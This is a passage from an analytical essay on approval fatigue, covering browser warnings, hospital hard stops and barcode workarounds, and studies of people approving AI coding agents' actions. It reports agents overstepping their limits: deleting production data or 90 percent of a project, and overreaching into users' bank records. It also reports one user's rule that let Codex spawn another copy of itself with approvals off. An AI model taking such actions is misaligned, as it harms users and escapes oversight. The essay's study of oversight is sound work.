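Most people heeded five of these six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies reported much worse results, but they tested older designs, and some participants said they clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can work and that their design matters a great deal.

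The differences between the rows probably have as much to do with the warnings' accuracy as with their design. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through those may be rational. Chrome users were about three times as likely to ignore the certificate warning as the malware warning, which both low prevalence and Herley's argument predict.

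People clicked through 33 percent of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome, a gap with several possible causes. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and called the connection untrusted. Chrome didn't let people click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, so a larger share of its remaining warnings were ones people were likely to dismiss. Firefox could also remember that a person had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times would dismiss one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome's users therefore saw more repeated prompts, and they may have paid less attention to each one.

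Chrome users showed other signs of fatigue. The most common type of certificate error made up 56 percent of these warnings, and people clicked through 82 percent of them. They clicked through 57 percent of the warnings for expired certificates, which were much less common. People also dismissed the most common error fastest. Roughly half of the decisions to continue took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. The two errors mean different things, so repetition may not be the only reason for these differences.

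Extra clicks seemed to do little. Chrome's designers added a second click to the malware warning to deter people, yet people bypassed it more often than Firefox's one-click version. Firefox's certificate warning needed three clicks, and about 85 percent of people who reached the last one completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that further clicks don't make them reconsider. They didn't test this in an experiment, but it fits Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' results, in which the useful designs made people deal with the information rather than just click more buttons.

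People also used what they already knew about a site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they hadn't visited before, but were less predictable about familiar ones. Trusting a familiar site is often sensible, although an attacker can infect it.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent. After the redesign was released in Chrome 37, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37 to 62 percent. This is a large improvement from visual design alone, but it may not carry over to agents. Leaving a suspicious website is nearly always safe, so a browser can steer everyone toward leaving, even if they don't understand the problem. Most of an agent's proposals are fine, so a prompt that steered developers toward "No" would stop a lot of useful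 work. Developers would have to read the command to know when the advice was wrong.

The four causes predict different remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Mechanism | Predicted remedy | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Show fewer prompts, vary their appearance, and make people interact with the important field | Strong for security warnings. Vance and colleagues found that varied warnings slowed the decline over three weeks. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' follow-up, forced interaction with the text resisted repetition, but only in a short task. |
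| Low prevalence | Raise the share of dangerous actions among those people review | Strong for visual search, where Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. Indirect for approval prompts. |
| Automation complacency | Remove competing tasks, and give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent | Experimental for flight simulation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it applies to AI agents. |
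| Reasonable decision about time | Make reading quicker, and ask only when the possible loss justifies it | Herley's cost estimates support it, as does Akhawe and Felt's finding that people mostly heeded the warnings that were usually right. It doesn't explain why appearance matters. |

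## What happened when hospitals made checks unavoidable?

Hospitals had trouble with ignored prompts long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the drug could react badly with another one. Clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of these alerts, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many overrides are correct, because the doctor knows something about the patient that isn't in the record. But overriding a valid alert can kill a patient, so some hospitals have made alerts much harder to get past.

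### From a dismissible alert to a hard stop

Hospital alerts differ in how much they demand of the clinician, and each type has a rough equivalent among approval gates.

| Type of alert | What the clinician must do to continue | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive alert | Nothing | A notice that doesn't hold the action |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the alert, sometimes with a reason | An ordinary approval prompt |
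| Near hard stop | Justify the order through a deliberately inconvenient procedure | A prompt that requires a written case for the action |
| Hard stop | Change the order, or get an exception from someone else | A rule that forbids the action or requires a second person's approval |

In medical terms, an ordinary approval prompt is only a soft stop, because the developer who wants the work done can approve the action without anyone else's agreement.

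*Use of a Computerized Forcing Function Improves Performance in Ordering Restraints* (2009) describes two ways of prompting emergency doctors to renew their orders to restrain patients, which otherwise expire. For six months, doctors got a soft stop, a reminder they could acknowledge and then ignore. For the next six months, they got a much harder stop and couldn't use the computer until they had dealt with it.

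Compared with the six months before, the median time to renew an order fell by 64 minutes with the reminder and by 56 minutes with the lockout, so the lockout was no improvement over the reminder on this measure. But doctors renewed orders far more often with the lockout, at 0.89 renewals for each hour a patient spent in restraints, against 0.23 with the reminder and 0.08 before it. A renewal on the computer doesn't prove that the doctor went back to look at the patient. Patients spent less time in restraints, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

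### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomized trial of a near hard stop in 2010. The stop applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic also known as Bactrim. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

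The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. For one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The other group kept the existing system, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

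Clinicians gave the desired response to 57 percent of near hard stops (111 of 194), compared with 14 percent of alerts in the other group (20 of 148). At the other group's rate, about 26 of the 194 orders would have stayed canceled, so the new alert seems to have prevented about 85 more.

The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so obviously better that leaving some patients with the pharmacist system would be unethical. After six months, the board ended the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

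That is roughly one serious delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial's main measure doesn't show. It counts a canceled order as a success even if the patient needed the antibiotic and the doctor gave up because the procedure was too much trouble. Some patients do need both drugs. About 300 a year still received the combination at these hospitals under the pharmacist system, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV.

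The near hard stop changed what clinicians did, but it is less clear how often it made them think again about the patient, since inconvenience alone could have caused many of the cancellations. Clinicians still overrode 83 of the 194 alerts, so even an alert this hard to bypass left many decisions to their judgment.

### Results from other hospitals

Hard stops have often worked elsewhere. A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues, summarized in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, covered 32 studies of them. Care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it. The evidence on patients' health was weaker, with improvements in half of the studies that measured it. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. None compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, the question raised by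 the warfarin trial.

Of the ten studies that reported what users thought, three found that users disliked the hard stops and looked for ways around them. At one hospital, clinicians had to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They recorded it no more often than before, and some avoided the template that contained the question. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. At a third hospital, many doctors took the quickest route through a required pain assessment, even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

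The last case is probably the most worrying for anyone who wants to add questions to an approval prompt. The doctors completed the mandatory step, but their answers were worse than no answers for the next person who relied on them. Hospitals that had more success tended to involve users in the design and respond quickly to complaints. One study attributed the good reception of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

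More recently, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed alerts of every strength in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. But only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which compared prescribing before and after the change. Only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal differences. The weaker designs probably make alerts look better than they are.

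All four studies of purely passive alerts also found a benefit. None was a randomized trial, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that useful information can sometimes change a decision without blocking anything.

### Overload or habituation?

Hospital staff often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, the medical counterpart of approval fatigue, but researchers rarely measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. A high override rate can mean that clinicians are worn out or that most of the alerts are wrong. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a lasting fall from baseline in the share of alerts that people handle appropriately.

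Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations against records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Under the overload explanation, clinicians have too much information to easily pick out the alerts that matter. Under the desensitization explanation, which is close to habituation, each alert becomes less effective as clinicians get used to it.

The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts. The acceptance rate for drug alerts had little room to fall, so the results for reminders are clearer.

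A clinician was 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference to acceptance.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for older patients. That drop was probably seasonal, because later in the season more patients say they have already had the vaccine elsewhere.

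The data therefore supported the overload explanation more, particularly overload from alerts that contain no new information. Clinicians dismissed repeat reminders 88 percent of the time when they had dismissed the first one, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. Dismissing a repeat is often sensible, because a clinician who has decided that a patient shouldn't have a test doesn't need to decide again at every visit.

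The evidence against habituation is weaker, partly because it comes from only six reminders. The clinicians were also already seeing thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been habituated to a new one before it appeared. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. In their own study, clinicians who saw more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload. They suggest that some unmeasured difference between patients may explain this.

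The reminders also usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record, which may have been a bad time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update something else right then. Norman's complaint about ill-timed confirmations also applies here.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

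In many hospitals, a nurse giving medication has to scan a barcode on the drug and another on the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alarm if they don't match. This is close to an interlock, because the system checks the match itself. Nurses can override the alarm, but they have to record a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five hospitals used these systems. They shadowed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, and reviewed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply closets and clipboards, or wore several copies on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some scanned one tablet's package several times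 when a dose needed several tablets, assuming the packages were all the same. Some muted the alarms to avoid waking patients.

Nurses overrode the patient check in 4.2 percent of cases and the drug check in 10.3 percent. Judging by the records, this was mostly due to broken equipment and bad planning, not the nurses themselves. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Of the 6,035 patient overrides that the researchers could classify, 3,631 happened because a wristband was missing or wouldn't scan. Patients chewed their wristbands, soaked them, or arrived with one from another hospital. Dead batteries and other equipment failures accounted for another 1,334.

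In some wards, the computer was on a cart too large to fit into the patient's room. Nurses left it in the corridor and took the scanner inside, so even when the system correctly detected that a drug was for someone else, they couldn't see the warning on the screen.

The override records also miss the more dangerous workarounds. A nurse who overrides the scan because a wristband is torn leaves a record, but if the nurse scans the copy on the doorjamb, the system records a correct match even if the wrong patient is in the bed. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often each workaround happened or how many patients it harmed, so the study is better evidence of what staff will do than of how much harm results.

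One of their findings also weakens the case for a second reviewer. Hospitals often require another nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and some of these nurses did so without looking at it. A second person who only adds a signature contributes no knowledge, whereas the other officers in Hawaii could have helped because they knew about the drill.

These problems have persisted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interview and observation studies, describes how interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work can easily undo the benefits of scanning. Staff also reported that scanning saved time compared with paper records, so they had reason to want a system that worked.

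### Connectors that fit only the right line

Some medical forcing functions rely on the shape of the equipment and need no scan, alert or decision. A hospital patient may have one tube carrying food to the stomach and another carrying drugs into a vein. If both tubes have the same kind of connector, a tired nurse can attach the food to the tube that leads into the vein, which can be fatal. Manufacturers can prevent this by giving feeding tubes a connector that doesn't fit the tubes used for veins.

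This works without the nurse having to read a warning, and repetition doesn't weaken it. Nurses also have very little reason to work around it, because making the correct connection is as quick as before. With barcodes, the safe route took longer than the unsafe one, especially when the scanner was broken.

Incompatible connectors can keep food out of a vein, but they can't stop staff from giving the wrong drug, or giving a drug to a patient who shouldn't have it. Adapters can also get around this safeguard, so a hospital that keeps a drawer full of them for convenience has lost much of the protection. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a credential that can't reach the production database. It also doesn't help when the system can't distinguish a dangerous action from a useful one.

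### How far the comparison holds

Clinicians in the warfarin trial were interrupted far less often than most people who supervise agents. The 1,981 clinicians received 342 alerts in six months, so at least 1,639 of them never saw one. A developer working with an agent could get through 342 ordinary approval prompts in a few days. The trial is good evidence that an obstacle can change decisions when people rarely encounter it, but it can't show how they would respond to their hundredth near hard stop of the day.

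The clinicians also had a shared standard for judging the order. They could look up the interaction and then had only to decide whether this patient was an exception. A developer looking at a shell command may have to work out what it does, why the agent wants to run it, and whether the plan behind it makes sense. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. Slowing down approval gives the developer more time, but they may still be unable to answer such questions.

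Hard stops therefore transfer best to a short list of actions that people already agree are dangerous, such as deleting a production database or sending customer records outside the company. The company can state these dangers in advance and ask only whether there is a good reason for an exception.

The exception has to be available quickly. If an agent repairing a payment system at three in the morning needs to restart a protected server, and the only person who can approve this is asleep, the outage lasts until that person wakes up, just as the patients in Philadelphia waited for their drugs. A company should record what happened to legitimate actions that its gates delayed or that people abandoned, because it won't notice the harm from delays if it counts only the disasters the gates prevented.

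Ancker and colleagues' advice to cut repeated alerts also applies to AI agents, but an approval should carry over only while the command and the files it runs stay the same, which software can check. A repeated reminder about the same patient usually contains the same facts, so hiding it loses little. A repeated command such as "npm test", however, can do something new if the agent has edited the script behind it. Claude Code's saved rules match the command, so they can skip the prompt even after the script has changed.

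The lesson from hospital barcodes applies to AI agents with little change. If developers keep bypassing a gate, the company should first check whether the gate works for ordinary tasks, before it disciplines anyone or adds another confirmation. A rule that stops every harmless file change obstructs developers much as a wristband that won't scan obstructs nurses. Fixing the rule removes a reason for the workaround. If the company forbids the workaround instead, developers may just continue it where the company can't see.

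## What do people do when an AI agent asks for approval?

Research on browsers and hospitals is only indirect evidence about approval prompts for AI agents. In 2026, researchers also published direct evidence, including an experiment, usage records, surveys and a collection of damage reports. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in justifying one of its own products, an AI model that approves actions in the user's place.

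### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that many users would no longer approve each action by default. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior.

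Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those given on the same commands by the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

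| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, so adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

This is partly because the classifier left little to catch, but the testers also did worse on the commands it missed, blocking 5 percent of them compared with 15 percent of the commands it blocked. If they had done as well on the classifier's misses as they did overall, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of 6.

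The testers were also working on an unfamiliar project. Developers who know their own systems might add more to the classifier than they did.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. A fair comparison would also need the false-alarm rate (the share of safe actions stopped) for both the testers and the classifier, measured under the same conditions.

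### How much of this was fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands weren't simply harder to recognize.

Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether any individual became less careful. People who approve prompts without reading them from the start also get through more prompts in an hour, so they may have made up a larger share of the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt.

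Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking commands at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, preventing roughly 36 of the 910 misses.

Some testers probably brought the habit of clicking through dialog boxes from other software. Others may have read the command without recognizing the danger, since someone who can't read shell commands will miss a dangerous one however alert they are. How likely this is depends on the testers' skills, which are a little unclear. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "paid developers".

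Testers may also have recognized the danger and not minded, since they had no files of their own at stake and could reasonably assume that the vendor's environment was safe to break. Some participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings made a similar assumption. So 13.6 percent may be too low for developers working on their own projects. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

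People can also fail while working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent while sensors and logs recorded their gaze, heart activity and clicks. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them.

Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Although they were reviewing finished code rather than permission requests, they were not approving it by reflex, and a rest or a more prominent prompt would not have helped them work out what to test.

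Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and some described deliberately neglecting to check its work. One accepted an agent's work without evaluating it despite knowing that this was bad, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

### People who caught more

In a different experiment, people with less technical knowledge did much better. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and payments. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

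This group blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing more often. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action. Many of their misses came from the least harmful overreach, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that action, they blocked 68 percent of the overreach.

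Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers faced only one such action in a whole session. Yan's task also ended before anyone could tire of it. Participants had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an agent to take, which may have primed them to look for problems. Any of these differences could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

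So the 13.6 percent isn't a fixed limit on human attention. But even under Yan's favorable conditions, 12 of the 34 people let the agent read private messages unrelated to its task, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

### What developers say they do

Developers differ in how carefully they say they read an agent's permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

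One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many to go through. But 76.6 percent of the survey respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If their answers are accurate, they are still reviewing requests and saving their attention for the riskier ones.

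In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one type without close review. This was most common for access to the internet and outside tools (36 percent) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21 percent).

Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The careful reviewers apparently think the code is what they need to check, but a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

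Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives a company reason to doubt that another security talk will make developers review requests more closely, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes anyone careless.

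These results are all self-reported by people who chose to take part. Respondents may also interpret "carefully" differently, and someone who believes they read every prompt can still miss a dangerous one.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's August announcement, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, put the figure at 93 percent. The fall in refusals from 7 percent to 3 percent may mean that users became less attentive, that Claude proposed fewer bad actions, or that the mix of users and commands changed.

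Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because it also depends on what the agent proposes. The share of prompts that a reviewer refuses is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the prevalence of dangerous actions, d is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops, and f is the reviewer's false-alarm rate. If 3 percent of prompts deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. Many other combinations give the same result, as these three imaginary reviewers show. Each sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30.

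| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Catches about as much as Anthropic's testers | 30 | 4 | 26 | 87% |
| Catches everything from a safer agent, and refuses some safe actions too | 3 | 3 | 27 | 0% |

An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate, although it doesn't get tired. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives from agents to act outside their sandbox, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Most of these requests are mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a simple script.

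Nobody knows what share of Claude Code's prompts deserve refusal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough clue from other agents, which customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified about 0.8 percent of these agents' actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and presumably most of those actions were wanted. If Claude Code is similar, the share of prompts that deserve refusal on safety grounds could be well under 3 percent. Many refusals would then have other reasons, such as a command being safe but unnecessary.

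Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. The same caution applies to this more encouraging figure. It is good evidence that users don't accept everything put in front of them, but a developer can reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library or changes too many files.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers are mostly watching for this kind of problem. Sixty-five percent said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, 54 percent when it takes a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers know what they asked for, so they don't need any knowledge of security to see that a plan doesn't fit. The 39 percent figure doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

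### Turning the prompts off

The approval rate also excludes users who no longer see prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 percent have one that allows any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Almost everyone who wrote rules has one this broad if the percentages cover all active users, but only about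 a quarter of active users do if they cover just the rule writers.

Sixty-two percent of users had either tried the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. These choices are very different, since someone who stops the prompts for one test command gives up little oversight. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which is clearer evidence that users are giving up oversight.

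Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals switched off.

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's February data, new users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of Claude Code sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

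This is plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works well when an agent is drifting in the wrong direction, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database.

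Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

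These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because the sample contained only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and if developers keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them as well as the classifier did. The data do show that harmful actions regularly get through manual approval in real work, where people have something to lose.

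Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is reasonable advice for someone who will read the command closely, but manual review gives very little protection to someone who reviews like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment.

### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

People also review agents' finished work, which usually takes longer than answering a prompt. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's reviewers can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

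Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. About half of them approved more often in the second half, and 28 percent approved less often. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, inline comments, which are notes on particular lines of code, fell by 22 percent, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because of longer queues rather than slower reading.

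Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much work, or they may have become habituated. The researchers favor habituation under a growing workload, mainly because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

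This argument isn't very convincing. Reviewers also have good reason to inspect less when their trust is justified. Comments are an uncertain measure of effort, since a reviewer who reads good code closely may have nothing to say. More approvals would therefore go with fewer comments if reviewers had become careless, but also if the code had improved.

In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient in general. But here, too, reviewers may have got used to agents, or the agents may have improved, since all of them received updates during the year.

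Yu and colleagues also found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. This is evidence against the idea that better agents alone explain the rise in approvals, because a better agent should get more approvals from new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

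The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and they accept that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved. Settling this would require finding out what share of the approved changes later proved faulty, and whether that share rose as reviewers gained experience. Even in the later halves, most of their reviews ended without an approval.

### Reports of damaged files

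*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 cases someone had suffered confirmed harm. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused any damage.

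The researchers then labeled the causes, and a report could have several. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. Some reports involved both problems.

Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a problem when the prompt doesn't show what a command will do. One report described the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, like "npm test", runs a script that the prompt doesn't show. The reports also describe people who removed a safeguard for a good reason and later regretted it. One person turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

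These reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 80 reports of automatic approval would imply a higher failure rate if a tenth of all sessions used it than if most did. For the same reason, the numbers don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than an unclear prompt.

The collection also leaves out the successes of human review, because a developer who reads a prompt and stops a harmful action has no damage to report. Many failures are probably missing too, since people have to notice the harm, blame the agent and write about it in public, and someone whose password was silently copied may never notice.

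The reports are more useful for choosing a remedy. A clearer prompt would not have helped users who had turned prompts off, unless it had persuaded them to leave prompts on. When a prompt showed only the command to run a script, and not what the script would do, making users look at it longer would have helped only if they had also opened the script.

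## Do steps that demand thought work better than a click?

A designer could make reviewers do some reasoning before the "Yes" button works, rather than just look at the prompt for longer. For example, reviewers might have to say which files a script will change. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function.

The idea has a similar name to Norman's but developed separately, in medicine. It concerns what people think about rather than the order in which they act. Software can check only for outward signs of thought, such as text entered in a box or a 30-second wait.

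### Croskerry's rules for diagnosis

Pat Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking. It proposes that doctors learn where their reasoning tends to go wrong and adopt rules that interrupt it there. For example, a doctor might make a rule of looking for a second broken bone on an X-ray after finding the first.

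*Cognitive debiasing 2*, a later review by Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), ranks forcing functions by strength. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Explicit "if this, then this" rules are weaker, and gentle encouragement is weaker still. Cognitive forcing functions depend on the clinician "consciously applying" an extra step of reflection, so nothing stops a doctor who forgets it. In this original form they force very little, and they work best for people who are already careful enough to remember the step.

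Results in medicine are mixed. Croskerry and colleagues themselves cite a study in which such strategies had only minor effects. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, and mental health professionals trained to recognize cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in written cases. But in another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

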